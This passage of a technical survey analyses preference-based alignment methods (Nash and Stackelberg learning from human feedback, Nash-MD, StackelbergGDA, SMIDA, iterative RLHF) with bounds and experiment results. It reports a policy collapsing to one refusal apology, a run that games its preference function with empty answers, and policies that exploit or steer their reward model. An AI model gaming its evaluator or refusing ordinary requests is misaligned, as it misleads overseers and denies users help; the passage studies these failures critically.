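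Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, obtain better guarantees by assuming that annotators choose less predictably when they care less. Each annotator has a benefit u(y) between 0 and 1 for each response and chooses by the Bradley-Terry formula, with βu(y) as the score. The number β sets how reliably choices follow benefits. The distortion of NLHF, the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average benefit to the policy's own, is then at most

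K = (β/2) · (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β)).

If annotators pick the worst possible response over the best 1 per cent of the time, β is about 4.6 and K is about 2.34. The guarantee also holds when the policy must stay within a fixed KL divergence of a reference policy. The distortion of RLHF is at least about β for large β, and it can grow exponentially in β under this KL constraint.

If each annotator makes only one comparison, no method can guarantee a ratio below K between the best possible average benefit and the average benefit it achieves. In the proof, a small minority gets a benefit of 1 from one response and nothing from the rest, while the majority gets a tiny benefit from every other response and nothing from that one. The group sizes are chosen so that every win rate is exactly one half. No method can then tell from the data which response the minority needs, even though that response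 has K times the average benefit of any other.

The upper bound comes from enclosing the curved choice probability between two straight lines. If U(y) is the average benefit of y, then

β[U(y)/(4K) − U(y′)/4] ≤ p(y ≻ y′) − 1/2 ≤ β[U(y)/4 − U(y′)/(4K)].

The Nash policy wins at least half the time against the best response. Substituting the policy for y and the best response for y′ makes the middle term at least zero, so the policy's average benefit is at least 1/K of the best.

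That argument fails for the SLHF leader, whose guaranteed win rate may be below one half. Gölz and colleagues leave open the distortion of methods other than RLHF, NLHF and the RLHF variant DPO. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) does not cover SLHF either, but part of its reasoning applies to any policy. A policy with a guaranteed win rate of v has an average benefit of at least that of the best response divided by K, minus (4/β)(1/2 − v). At β = 4.6, this deduction is 0.04 for D in the four-response example and 0.09 for A in the running example. The deduction matters little if the best response has an average benefit of 0.8, but if that benefit is 0.1, there is no guarantee for either D or A.

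The two straight lines also give a ratio for the leader when β is small. Let x be the leader's response, y* the response with the highest average benefit, and z the response that beats y* most often. The leader chose x, so no response beats x more often than z beats y*, and in particular p(z ≻ x) ≤ p(z ≻ y*). Bounding the left side from below and the right side from above gives

U(x) ≥ U(y*)/K − (1 − 1/K)U(z) ≥ (2/K − 1)U(y*),

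where the last step uses U(z) ≤ U(y*).

| β | Upper bound on distortion, NLHF | Upper bound on distortion, SLHF leader |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.08 | 1.18 |
| 2 | 1.31 | 1.91 |
| 3 | 1.66 | 4.83 |

The leader's bound disappears at β ≈ 3.8, where annotators choose the worst possible response over the best about 2 per cent of the time. A sharper argument might extend the bound to larger β. The table therefore shows that the leader does tolerably well when choices are noisy, but it does not establish that the leader does badly when they are reliable.

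### Groups and proportional shares

Brodkey and colleagues tested whether a good average can hide bad results for some groups, using ratings of four coffees from 3,369 people. Compared with serving the four coffees equally often, NLHF raised the population's average benefit but lowered the benefit for several groups. The average distortion for the worst-off group was 1.28 under NLHF, 1.12 under equal serving, and 1.08 under their own method, which can serve different mixes to different groups. Like NLHF, the SLHF leader treats every group the same, but it always chooses one coffee instead of a mix.

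Kim and colleagues propose that a response's probability should be at least some positive fraction of the share of annotators who rank it first. RLHF and NLHF both fail this test, and so does the SLHF leader, which gives no probability to the first choices of annotators outside the group it favours. Kim and colleagues explain that pairwise data cannot determine probabilities exactly proportional to first-choice shares, because different populations can produce the same win rates. D's proportional share would be 45 per cent in one of the two populations behind the four-response table and zero in the other.

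Pairwise data do limit first-choice shares, which is the basis of their method. Everyone who ranks a response first prefers it to every rival, so its first-choice share cannot exceed its guaranteed win rate. In the four-response example, this limits D to 45 per cent and the others to 33 per cent each. In the running example, the limits are 40, 35 and 25 per cent, which add up to 100, so they must be the actual shares.

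The SLHF leader therefore gives the response that, judging by win rates alone, could have the most first-choice support. A proportional policy would use the same guaranteed win rates but give each response a probability in proportion to its rate, so D would get about 31 per cent in the four-response example. Users could then receive other responses even when there is a Condorcet winner.

### If the user receives the follower's response

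The leader's mistakes matter less if users receive the follower's response. In the four-response example, the follower answers D with A, B or C, each of which 55 per cent of annotators prefer to D. It answers the other three responses as in the running example, so it never gives D. Without KL penalties, no follower gives a Condorcet loser, because a best reply either beats the leader's response or, when nothing beats that response, ties with it. The leader's choice of D could then be harmless, because D would be a draft that Pásztor and colleagues' method improves.

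However, a response can beat D and still lose heavily to A, B and C. Suppose 60 per cent of annotators prefer a fifth response, F, to D, but only 10 per cent prefer it to each of A, B and C. The following population produces these win rates, with the three cyclic orders of A, B and C equally common in every row.

| Share of annotators | Ranking, best to worst |
|---|---|
| 50% | A, B and C; then F; then D |
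| 40% | D; then A, B and C; then F |
| 5% | F; then A, B and C; then D |
| 5% | F; then D; then A, B and C |

D now guarantees a win rate of 0.40, still more than the 0.33 of A, B and C, so the leader gives D. The follower gives the reply that the most annotators prefer to D. This is F, which wins 60 per cent of the time, against 55 per cent for A, B or C. Users therefore receive F, which 90 per cent of annotators rank below all three members of the Smith set. If a user asks again and the follower revises F, it gives A, B or C, and its later replies stay in the cycle.

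## Training methods and experiments with language models

The equilibria described so far assign a probability to every possible response. A language model has too many possible responses to store a probability for each, so training has to approach an equilibrium by sampling responses, comparing them and adjusting the model's weights. Each of the main algorithms has a version for games small enough to store every probability in a table and an approximate version for language models. The convergence guarantees apply only to the version for small games.

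### Nash-MD

Munos and colleagues compute the NLHF solution with the Nash-MD (mirror descent) algorithm. It starts from the reference policy π₀ and repeats three steps, with step size η and penalty strength τ.

1. Blend the current policy with the reference: μ_t(y) proportional to π_t(y)^(1 − ητ) · π₀(y)^(ητ).
2. Find each response's win rate against the blend, p(y ≻ μ_t).
3. Shift probability towards the responses that win more: π_{t+1}(y) proportional to μ_t(y) exp(η p(y ≻ μ_t)).

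In the running example with an even reference policy, the first blend is also even. B has the highest win rate against it, at 0.533, compared with 0.517 for A and 0.450 for C, so Nash-MD starts by moving in the same direction as RLHF. But C becomes rarer, and once it makes up less than 30 per cent of the blend, A's win rate exceeds B's. At τ = 0.1, the policy settles at 44 per cent A, 32 per cent B and 24 per cent C.

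A simpler method would play against the current policy instead of the blend. Without a penalty, such self-play can circle the equilibrium indefinitely, and the standard guarantee covers only the average of all the policies so far. Using that average would mean storing many old copies of a language model. With a penalty, self-play does converge, but the known rate depends on the smallest probability in the reference policy, which for a language model is minute. Nash-MD's latest policy converges at a rate that avoids this problem. If the step size shrinks on a suitable schedule, then after T steps

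KL(π*, π_T) ≤ 8 / (τ²(T + 1)).

At τ = 0.008, the value Munos and colleagues used in their experiments, the right side of the bound is 125,000/(T + 1), which is too large to guarantee much about a run of a few thousand steps. The algorithm may do better than the bound.

For language models, the trainer draws y from the current model and y′ from an opponent, and moves the weights in the direction

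∇ log π(y) · [p(y ≻ y′) − 1/2 − τ log(π(y)/π₀(y))].

This makes y more likely if it wins more than half the time and is not already much more likely than under π₀. The opponent is again a blend, now with a fixed weight β on the initial model. At β = 0 the method is self-play, and at β = 1 the opponent is always the initial model.

Munos and colleagues tried a range of values for the weight β on a summarisation task, with PaLM 2 Large as an outside judge. The policy trained at β = 0.125 won 59.8 per cent of comparisons with an RLHF policy and 59.2 per cent with the self-play policy. The policy trained at β = 1 won only 14.8 per cent against RLHF. It won 94.3 per cent against the initial model, the only opponent it had trained against, while the β = 0.125 policy won 98.2 per cent. They did not tune each method separately, and they warn that the comparison cannot establish that NLHF is better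 than RLHF.

### StackelbergGDA

Pásztor and colleagues approximate the SLHF solution with StackelbergGDA (gradient descent ascent). At each step, the leader moves up the gradient of the SLHF objective with step size η_L, and the follower moves down it with step size η_F. The algorithm then projects both policies back onto valid probabilities. The ratio κ = η_F/η_L is set above 1 so that the follower adapts faster. When the policies are stored as tables of probabilities, their average over T steps converges, with an error that shrinks roughly as 1/√T. Pásztor and colleagues leave open whether the latest policies also converge.

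The version for language models trains one model in both roles by giving it two prompts, the second of which adds the model's own answer and the instruction "Improve the previous answer!" The judge then supplies p = p(y ≻ y′), and the trainer lowers

−(p − τ_L k_L) log π(y) + κ(p + τ_F k_F) log ω(y′ | y),

averaged over a batch, where k_L = log(π(y)/π₀(y)) and k_F = log(ω(y′ | y)/ω₀(y′ | y)) measure how far each role has drifted. (Pásztor and colleagues print plain ratios in place of the logarithms, and a minus sign before the follower's penalty. That sign would reward the follower for drifting, so it may be a misprint. The form here follows from their objective.)

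Suppose the leader gives A, the follower replies with C, and p is 0.40. The trainer may subtract a constant such as 0.5 from p to reduce noise, which leaves −0.10. The update then makes A less likely as a first answer and C more likely as a reply to A. The second change gets κ times as much weight as the first.

StackelbergGDA generates two responses per prompt, as most NLHF methods do. It does not sample from Nash-MD's blended policy, because that sampling involves two models and takes more compute.

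### SMIDA

Formenti and colleagues combine the two approaches in Stackelberg Mirror Descent-Ascent, or SMIDA. Applied to SLHF, its updates are

ω_{t+1}(y′ | y) proportional to ω_t(y′ | y)^(1 − η_F τ_F) · ω₀(y′ | y)^(η_F τ_F) · exp(−η_F p(y ≻ y′)),

π_{t+1}(y) proportional to π_t(y)^(1 − η_L τ_L) · π₀(y)^(η_L τ_L) · exp(η_L s_t(y)),

where s_t(y) is the leader's win rate against the current follower plus the follower's penalty. They prove that the latest policies converge linearly, meaning that the error bound falls by a constant factor at every step. The factor is 1 − η_F τ_F for the follower and 1 − η_L τ_L for the leader, provided that η_L τ_L < η_F τ_F ≤ 1. If η_L τ_L is 0.1, for example, 50 steps shrink the leader's factor to about 0.005.

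The proof is short because the follower's target does not depend on the leader's policy, and each step closes a constant fraction of the follower's remaining distance to that target, measured in log-probabilities. The leader's scores are too high by exactly τ_F KL(ω_t, ω*). This error goes to zero as the follower converges, so the leader's target soon becomes fixed too. In NLHF, each player's target changes whenever the other player's policy changes, which is why self-play can cycle.

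The theorem resolves the question that Pásztor and colleagues left open, but it has little direct use because the penalised game already has an explicit solution, and with η_F τ_F = 1 the follower reaches its part of that solution in one step. SMIDA is more useful as a template for training neural networks, where no explicit solution is available. Formenti and colleagues' neural version, Deep-SMIDA, was unstable until they started both players at the same learning rate and gradually raised the follower's to 2.5 times the leader's.

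### Why the order of play can matter again

For tables of probabilities, the order of play does not change the solution. A slow follower in SMIDA would delay the leader but would not cause it to reach a wrong solution.

Neural networks can lose the concave-convex shape that this depends on, because averaging the weights of two networks does not generally average their probabilities. *What is Local Optimality in Nonconvex-Nonconcave Minimax Optimization?* (Jin, Netrapalli and Jordan, 2019) illustrates the problem with the function sin(x + y), where one player chooses x to minimise it and the other chooses y to maximise it. The second player can always reach their best value, so the result is 1 if y is chosen second and −1 if x is chosen second. No pair of numbers is a Nash equilibrium. Randomising would give an average of 0 in either order, but training normally produces one set of weights.

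Training finds at best a solution that small changes cannot improve, and Jin and colleagues argue that the definition of such a solution should reflect the order of play. At a local Nash equilibrium, neither player can gain from a small change while the other's strategy stays fixed. At a local minimax point, the second player can't gain from a small change, and the first can't gain from one after the second makes its best small adjustment in reply. *Optimality and Stability in Non-Convex Smooth Games* (2020) shows that, under mild continuity assumptions, local Nash equilibria are a special class of local minimax points.

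Another of Jin and colleagues' examples separates the two. Let the first player choose x to make

f(x, y) = −x² + 5xy − y²

small, and let the second choose y to make it large. The origin is not a local Nash equilibrium, because with y fixed at 0 the first player gains by moving x in either direction. But the second player's best reply to x is y = 2.5x, which gives f = 5.25x². A first player who expects that reply stays at 0, so the origin is a local minimax point.

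When both players take small steps along their own gradients, the pair converges on this point, the origin, if the second player's step size is larger than the first's, and moves away from it if the step size is smaller. Jin and colleagues prove a more general result for an idealised setting where the second player learns far faster than the first. Apart from degenerate cases, the points at which gradient descent ascent can stably settle are then exactly the local minimax points, though training may not settle at all.

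This supports a fast follower, but the single-model version of StackelbergGDA matches the theory only loosely. Both roles share the same weights, so neither can learn at its own speed. The optimiser, AdamW, also rescales each weight's update by the recent size of its gradients, so a larger κ mostly makes the updates favour the follower's task over the leader's. In Pásztor and colleagues' smallest model, raising κ from 1 to 5 to 10 lowered the leader's win rate over the initial model from 0.761 to 0.723 to 0.710. The follower's win rate rose from 0.784 to 0.806, then fell to 0.783.

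In the risk-sensitive games of Horwitz and colleagues, the leader is the policy, and the fast follower is a running estimate of the bias in the leader's gradient rather than a second policy. In a numerical illustration with batches of 15 samples, using this estimate to correct the gradient reduced the final squared error about fiftyfold.

### Five attributes as five annotators

Pásztor and colleagues ran their main experiments on HelpSteer2, a set of 11,826 dialogues that people rated for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. They fitted a separate reward model to each attribute, counting lower complexity and lower verbosity as better, and treated the five models as annotators. The preference function p(y ≻ y′) is the share of the five models that score y at least as high as y′.

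To look for cycles, they compared 20 responses to each validation prompt, five from each of four models. The majority preferences contained a cycle for 57 per cent of the prompts. Scores for single attributes can therefore combine into cyclic preferences, but this percentage overstates how often the Nash and Stackelberg solutions differ. Twenty responses contain 1,140 triples, and a prompt is counted even if only one of them is cyclic. A cycle among mediocre responses does not affect either solution if some other response beats them all.

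The five annotators are reward models that only roughly match human ratings. On held-out data, they agreed with the ratings 78 per cent of the time for verbosity, 65 per cent for complexity, 61 per cent for correctness, 60 per cent for helpfulness and 59 per cent for coherence. Some of the cycles may therefore come from the reward models' errors. Two of the five votes also go to short, simple answers regardless of their content.

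Three policies were trained from Qwen2.5-0.5B, a model with half a billion parameters, for 1,000 steps each, using StackelbergGDA, Nash-MD and RLOO, a standard RLHF method. Several settings were tried for each method, and the one with the highest win rate over the initial model was kept. This selection rule is not neutral, because neither the Stackelberg nor the Nash equilibrium maximises that win rate. The setting kept for Nash-MD was β = 0.75, which makes the opponent close to the initial model. In Munos and colleagues' summarisation experiment, β = 0.75 was one of the weaker settings and won 28.4 per cent of comparisons with RLHF.

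### Leader and follower against Nash-MD

Pásztor and colleagues repeated the comparison with models of 1.5 and 3 billion parameters. The table gives the win rates on the preference function used for training.

| Comparison | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader against Nash-MD | 0.503 | 0.377 | 0.362 |
| Follower against Nash-MD | 0.594 | 0.511 | 0.493 |
| Follower against leader | 0.605 | 0.687 | 0.688 |
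| Nash-MD against the initial model | 0.721 | 0.791 | 0.801 |
| Leader against the initial model | 0.734 | 0.707 | 0.681 |
| Follower against the initial model | 0.800 | 0.813 | 0.821 |

At the smallest model size, the leader ties with Nash-MD and the follower beats both. At the larger sizes, the leader clearly loses to Nash-MD and the follower only ties with it. The leader's losses are consistent with game theory, because a Nash policy wins at least half the time against any policy that cannot see its response. Another possible explanation is incomplete training, since the 3B leader was still improving when training ended at 2,000 steps. Pásztor and colleagues suggest that a different κ might close the gap, though it would probably make the follower worse.

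The follower's 0.594 at the smallest size is harder to square with the theory. In that comparison the follower revises its own leader's answer and never sees Nash-MD's, so for Nash-MD it is an ordinary opponent, and a true Nash policy would hold it to one half. The KL penalties loosen this limit to

1/2 + τ[KL(π′, π₀) − KL(π*, π₀)],

where π′ is the overall distribution of the follower's answers. At τ = 0.001, reaching 0.594 would take a difference of 94 between the two divergences. That is possible for long texts, and Pásztor and colleagues do not report the divergences. More likely, Nash-MD had not reached its equilibrium, or a network this small can't represent it in one pass. The follower's answer comes from two generations, and the second can build on the first. Its win is therefore evidence that the two-step procedure produces better answers in practice, but the Stackelberg equilibrium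 need not be the reason.

### What the follower gains from seeing the answer

In theory, the follower's advantage comes from fitting its reply to the response it is given. Pásztor and colleagues ran another experiment that makes it possible to measure this advantage, in which they asked each trained model to improve the other models' answers. Combining these results with the earlier ones shows how well the 0.5B follower does when it revises the answer it is competing against and when it revises its own leader's answer.

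| Opponent | Follower revises the leader's answer | Follower revises the opponent's answer | Nash-MD answers afresh | Nash-MD revises the opponent's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial model | 0.800 | 0.803 | 0.721 | 0.708 |
| RLOO | 0.656 | 0.665 | 0.607 | 0.600 |
| Nash-MD | 0.594 | 0.600 | 0.500 | 0.493 |
| SLHF leader | 0.605 | 0.606 | 0.497 | 0.476 |

The follower's two columns are almost identical. Its win rate against Nash-MD is only 0.006 higher when it sees Nash-MD's answer instead of its own leader's. In the running example, a follower wins 50 per cent of the time against the Nash mix if it can't see the response and 65.5 per cent if it can. Nash-MD's drafts are about as good as the leader's, so the small gain probably isn't due to poor drafts spoiling the revisions. The follower seems to have learned to write better answers in general, with little tailoring to the answer it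 is trying to beat. The models' answers to a given prompt may also be so alike that one draft is as useful as another.

Training a model to revise answers clearly helps. The initial model, without that training, won only 36 per cent of comparisons with the originals when told to improve Nash-MD's answers. Nash-MD does no better when it revises than when it answers afresh, but it wasn't trained to revise either. A fairer test would train a Nash policy on the same revision prompt, or give it two attempts and keep the better one. Without such a test, the extra generation and the training in revision could account for the whole difference.

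### Sampling up to five times

Pásztor and colleagues also tested whether sampling more responses helps individual users. They picked one of the five attributes at random to represent a user, drew N responses from a model, and kept the one that scored best on that attribute. The win rates below are against the initial model, which also generated N responses.

| Responses drawn | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
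|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLOO | 0.594 | 0.464 | 0.403 | 0.366 | 0.338 |
| Nash-MD | 0.726 | 0.718 | 0.720 | 0.719 | 0.718 |
| Leader, then follower | 0.738 | 0.773 | 0.773 | 0.767 | 0.765 |

RLOO had collapsed to giving every prompt the same apology for being "unable to engage in conversations about political topics", so drawing more samples did not improve its results, while the initial model's results kept improving. This collapse also makes RLOO a weak stand-in for RLHF in the other comparisons.

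The leader and follower's average win rate rises by 0.035 with the second response and does not improve after that. The average combines two opposite trends. Between one response and five, the win rate rises from 0.670 to 0.803 on correctness and from 0.692 to 0.791 on helpfulness, but falls from 0.714 to 0.592 on complexity. Pásztor and colleagues conclude that the method scales with additional computation at inference time, but the averages support this only for the first revision.

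Nash-MD drew each response independently of its earlier attempts, whereas the follower always received the previous response as input. In the theoretical example with three equal groups, this difference explains the entire advantage, since drawing from the Nash mix without repeats satisfies users just as quickly. The obvious control for the language model experiments is a Nash policy that is given its earlier answers and must produce a different one.

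### A high score for empty answers

The small experiments used the same preference function to train and evaluate the models, so a model could score well without giving useful answers. This happened in one run at 1.5 billion parameters with κ = 1. The leader won 85.0 per cent of comparisons with the initial model and the follower won 85.1 per cent, the best results of the five values of κ, but the model answered every prompt with a short, uninformative offer to help if the user supplied more detail.

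Pásztor and colleagues attribute the empty answers' win rate of 0.85 to overfitting on verbosity and complexity, but winning every comparison on those two attributes would give only 0.40. To reach 0.85, the empty answers must also have won at least 75 per cent of the comparisons on helpfulness, correctness and coherence, taken together. The reward models for these three attributes were barely better than chance on held-out human ratings. The run scored very well on the method's own measure, and only reading the answers revealed the failure, so the other win rates on this preference function also deserve some suspicion.

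### The run with eight billion parameters

In their largest experiment, Pásztor and colleagues started from an 8B version of Llama 3.1 that the Tulu 3 project had trained to imitate good answers, and used a 70B critic model for the pairwise feedback. They tested the result on two benchmarks. In AlpacaEval 2.0, a version of GPT-4, which took no part in the training, compares a model's answers with those of a reference model, and the length-controlled score corrects for the judge's bias toward long answers. IFEval uses a program to check whether answers obey explicit instructions, such as a word limit.

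| Model | AlpacaEval, length-controlled | AlpacaEval, raw | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial model | 8.83 | 14.26 | 67.46 |
| SLHF leader | 35.04 | 25.59 | 71.71 |
| SLHF follower | 44.57 | 34.47 | 61.92 |
| Tulu 3 with DPO | 33.37 | 40.15 | 75.23 |

The follower again improves on the leader, by 9.5 points on the length-controlled score, so the benefit of revision is not an artefact of the training judge. Tulu 3's DPO model, trained from the same starting point, does better than the follower on the raw score and much better on IFEval.

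Revision lowers the follower's IFEval score by nearly ten points. Most of this drop comes from the role rather than the training, since the untrained initial model falls from 67.46 to 59.89 when it acts as the follower. Pásztor and colleagues suspect that the longer prompt is the cause. The judge may also prefer a revision that improves the style of an answer but breaks the user's word limit, even if it doesn't help the user. The researchers propose adding rewards that a program can check.

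This run had no Nash-MD baseline, so it shows that SLHF works at a moderately large scale, but not that it works better than NLHF. The score of 44.57 is also not exceptional for a model of this size. *General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (Umer, Mohsin and colleagues, 2026) reports 56.51 for a single policy trained from a different starting point, Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Its preference model compares responses along several dimensions and can represent cycles, and its training method keeps any one dimension from dominating the update. Allowing for cycles was not enough by itself, since a self-play method in the paper's tests scored 39.45 with this kind of preference model and 42.55 with ordinary Bradley-Terry scores, using 8B models for both.

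### A second comparison of SLHF and NLHF

No other group appears to have repeated the SLHF experiments in full, but Formenti and colleagues included a small comparison in their 2026 paper. They used Nash-MD and StackelbergGDA to train Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on the same 2,000 prompts, and had an outside model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, judge the answers to 500 other prompts. The SLHF leader beat the Nash policy 54.9 per cent of the time, compared with 37.7 per cent in Pásztor and colleagues' run at the same model size.

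The two experiments used models of the same size but differed in almost everything else. Pásztor and colleagues trained for 1,500 steps with Nash-MD and 2,000 with SLHF. Formenti and colleagues trained each policy for 63 steps, updated all the weights instead of a small added set, and used a different preference model and an independent judge. With 500 prompts, the standard error of a win rate can reach 2.2 percentage points, and each method had only one training run, so a lead of 4.9 points is weak evidence.

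Formenti and colleagues' leader, which they had not trained to win preferences, did about as well as the SLHF leader, winning 50.7 per cent against it and 54.9 per cent against the Nash policy. They did not compare any of the three with the initial model, so it is unclear how much the short training runs improved the answers. Together, the two sets of experiments do not establish whether the SLHF leader or the Nash policy gives better first answers.

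### Searching for an evaluator's errors

NLHF and SLHF both rely on an accurate preference function, whose flexibility makes it harder to estimate. Formenti and colleagues analyse a case in which scores describe the annotators' preferences perfectly. A reward model can then combine information from all of a response's comparisons, while a method that estimates each pair separately cannot. With K responses and the same number of annotations, the upper bound on the largest error is greater for the pairwise method by a factor of order √K. For 100 responses and 95 per cent confidence, their formulas give a factor of about six. Neural preference models also share information between pairs, so the difference is probably smaller in practice, but training will still lead a policy to exploit whatever errors there are.

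Their main experiment uses this tendency. They trained five preference models on separate sets of comparisons, then had two language models play a leader-follower game. The leader answers a prompt, and the follower reads the answer and writes an alternative. The follower is rewarded for raising the variance of the five models' predictions about which answer is better, and the leader for lowering it. If disagreement among the preference models indicates that they are wrong, the follower will produce comparisons worth sending to human annotators.

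Disagreement among the five models was a moderately good signal of error. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash standing in for human judgment, their average prediction was right 92.0 per cent of the time in the tenth of comparisons where they disagreed least, and 59.4 per cent in the tenth where they disagreed most. The closeness of the average prediction to one half was a slightly better signal, but it would fail as a payoff because a follower that can see the leader's answer could copy it and produce a perfect tie every time.

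Training raised the average variance on new prompts from 0.0051 to 0.0139. In one comparison from the trained models, on a question about packs of cutlery, the leader reached the right answer through muddled reasoning and the follower gave a neat but wrong answer. Variance exceeded a set threshold in 10 per cent of the untrained models' comparisons and 33.7 per cent of the trained models' comparisons. The share of all comparisons that exceeded the threshold and that the evaluator also got wrong rose from 4.4 to 9.6 per cent.

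Training against a leader that changed during training also kept the follower's answers more sensible. The follower obeyed all the instructions in 35.1 per cent of IFEval prompts, compared with 28.3 per cent for one trained against a fixed leader.

The untrained models' comparisons reveal more evaluator errors per label, which makes the doubled yield less impressive. Overall, the evaluator was wrong on 19.4 per cent of the trained models' comparisons and 34.3 per cent of the untrained models'. Among comparisons above the threshold, the error rates were 29.7 per cent for the trained models and, calculated from the figures above, roughly 44 per cent for the untrained models. Human labels usually cost far more than generated text, so a developer could generate several times as many comparisons with the untrained models, send only the most disputed ones to annotators, and find more errors for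 the same money. The errors that training uncovers might still be more valuable if they are the ones a policy would exploit. Formenti and colleagues have not yet tested whether correcting them makes the evaluator harder to exploit.

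## When the policy leads and the evaluator follows

In NLHF and SLHF, two policies compete for an annotator's choice, so one player's gain is the other's loss. In iterative RLHF, the players are a policy and a reward model. A developer trains the policy against the reward model, asks annotators to compare the new policy's responses, retrains the reward model on their choices, and repeats. This game is general-sum because training pushes the policy towards high scores and the reward model towards accurate ones. The order of play can therefore change the result even if the reward model reacts only to the policy's overall mix of responses.

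Either player can lead. *A Ranking Game for Imitation Learning* (2022) gives an algorithm for each order. When the policy leads, the reward function trains almost to convergence on the current policy's behaviour, and the policy then takes a few steps. In 2024 Jacob Makar-Limanov and colleagues brought this order to RLHF with a method called STA-RLHF, which nests the reward model's training inside the policy's. Most of the same researchers went further in work on actor-critic learning, where a critic estimates how well a policy will do. Prakash, He and colleagues (2025), in *Bilevel Policy Optimization with Nyström Hypergradients*, gave the policy a gradient that accounts for changes in the critic. Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, derived the corresponding gradient for a reward model trained on the policy's own responses,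 and studied what goes wrong when developers leave part of it out. (In *PARL*, the reward designer leads instead.)

### A line refitted at every output

Let y measure how assertive an answer is, with 0 for the reference policy's usual style. The true utility of an answer is U(y) = 3y − y², which peaks at y = 1.5. The reward model must be a straight line through the origin, r(y) = wy. Once the policy's output is fixed, annotators report its true utility and the developer refits the line to pass through that point, so w = 3 − y. The policy's objective also subtracts y²/4 for leaving the reference style, in place of a KL penalty.

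A policy that takes w as given maximises wy − y²/4 by choosing y = 2w. The evaluator refits to w = 3 − y, so both players are best-responding when y = 2 and w = 1. A policy that anticipates the refitting instead maximises (3 − y)y − y²/4 by choosing y = 1.2.

| | Output y | Slope w | True utility | Utility minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual best responses | 2 | 1 | 2.00 | 1.0 |
| Policy anticipates refitting | 1.2 | 1.8 | 2.16 | 1.8 |

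(If y = 0, every line fits perfectly, so y = 0 with a flat line is also a Nash equilibrium. Setting the slope to 3 there excludes it.)

The reward model scores the output correctly in both rows. At y = 2, its only error is in the slope. The line rises by 1 per unit of assertiveness, while the true utility is falling at the same rate. A short-sighted policy therefore has no incentive to become less assertive. A policy with foresight accounts for how the line will move to fit its output, so its payoff is the true utility minus the cost.

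Foresight cannot lower the policy's payoff, because the evaluator has a unique best reply, but it can lower users' utility. If the cost is y² instead of y²/4, mutual best responses give y = 1 and a true utility of 2.00. The policy with foresight chooses y = 0.75, which reduces the true utility to 1.69, because its cost falls by more than users' utility does.

In practice developers alternate between updating the two models, but in this example the process doesn't converge if each update is a full best response. Each round takes the output from y to 6 − 2y, which doubles its distance from 2. Starting at 1.9, the next outputs are 2.2, 1.6, 2.8, 0.4 and 5.2. If the policy moves only a fraction of the way to its new best response each time, the process converges for any fraction below two thirds. However, it converges to 2, because the policy's updates still don't account for how the evaluator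 will respond.

### The gradient with foresight

Let θ be the policy's parameters and φ the reward model's. The policy's objective is J(θ, φ), the average score minus the KL penalty, and the reward model's loss on the policy's responses is L(θ, φ). After retraining, the reward model's parameters are φ*(θ), so the leader's payoff is F(θ) = J(θ, φ*(θ)). By the chain rule,

dF/dθ = ∂J/∂θ + (∂J/∂φ)(dφ*/dθ).

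To find dφ*/dθ, note that φ* minimises the loss, so ∂L/∂φ is zero there and stays zero as θ changes. Differentiating that condition gives

(∂²L/∂φ²)(dφ*/dθ) + ∂²L/∂φ∂θ = 0,

and therefore

dF/dθ = ∂J/∂θ − (∂J/∂φ)(∂²L/∂φ²)⁻¹(∂²L/∂φ∂θ).

The first term is the ordinary policy gradient, which treats the reward model as fixed. Gauthier and colleagues call the second term the parameter-steering gradient. In the line example, the terms are 3 − 1.5y and −y. The first is zero at y = 2, and the sum of both terms is zero at y = 1.2.

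The same gradient results from ordinary policy training with a bonus added to each response's score:

r(y) + g · I(y), where I(y) = −(∂²L/∂φ²)⁻¹ ∇ℓ(y).

Here ℓ(y) is the loss on the single response y, and I(y) is its influence function, the rate at which the reward model's parameters would change if y had slightly more weight in the training data. The vector g is the gradient of the score with respect to φ, averaged over the policy's responses. The bonus for y is therefore the rate at which the policy's average score would rise if the reward model trained a little more on y.

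With pairwise data, annotators compare the policy's response y with a response y′ from a fixed reference policy. Let P(y ≻ y′) be the reward model's prediction under the Bradley-Terry model. The gradient of its loss on one comparison is

∇ℓ(y, y′) = [P(y ≻ y′) − p(y ≻ y′)] ∇(r(y) − r(y′)),

where the bracket is the reward model's overconfidence in y. The bonus for y becomes the average over y′ of g · I(y, y′), with I(y, y′) = −(∂²L/∂φ²)⁻¹ ∇ℓ(y, y′). If the policy supplies both responses, its influence on the choice of y′ adds a further term.

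The running example of responses A, B and C shows how a pairwise loop can fail. Suppose the policy always gives one response, annotators compare it with each of the other two, and the developer refits the scores to those comparisons alone. Each round omits the comparison between those two, and without a KL penalty the policy cycles endlessly from A to C to B and back to A. If a leader instead chooses a single response knowing what scores will result, its payoff relative to the average score of all three is 0.07 for A, 0.16 for B and −0.23 for C. It therefore stays with B, which RLHF also chooses from evenly sampled comparisons.

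### Performative stability and optimality

Machine learning researchers study loops like these as performative prediction, which Juan Perdomo and colleagues introduced in 2020 for models whose deployment changes the data they are used on. A model is performatively stable if it is the best choice for the data its own deployment produces. It is performatively optimal if no other model would do better when each is judged on the data its own deployment would produce. In the line example, y = 2 is stable and y = 1.2 is optimal. If repeated retraining converges, it reaches a stable point, but nothing in the process shows whether a better point exists.

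Gauthier and colleagues prove a result of this kind for outputs with many dimensions. The true utility has a smooth peak around a target, and the reward model is linear, with weights w. In each round, the policy plays its exact best response, which is a multiple of w, and the reward model takes a gradient step on its squared error. That step changes w only by a multiple of the policy's output, so the weights can grow or shrink but cannot change direction. The policy therefore stays on the line set by the initial weights and cannot reach the target unless that line passes through it.

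Under the proposition's conditions, the policy also converges to a point beyond the best one on its own line. One of those conditions nearly assumes this result. Ignoring weight decay, it requires the reward model to score the policy's output below its true utility until the policy reaches the best point, so the weights are still growing when the policy passes it. The process stops where the score equals the true utility, as at y = 2 in the line example. The proposition covers only standard training and does not prove that a policy with foresight would reach the target.

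A more flexible reward model can remove the problem even if the policy is short-sighted. If the developer fits a curve of the form ay + by² to any two different non-zero outputs, the fit is exact, further data cannot change it, and the policy chooses 1.2. Keeping old data helps less if the reward model is too simple. A straight line fitted to every past output makes the alternation settle, but still at 2.

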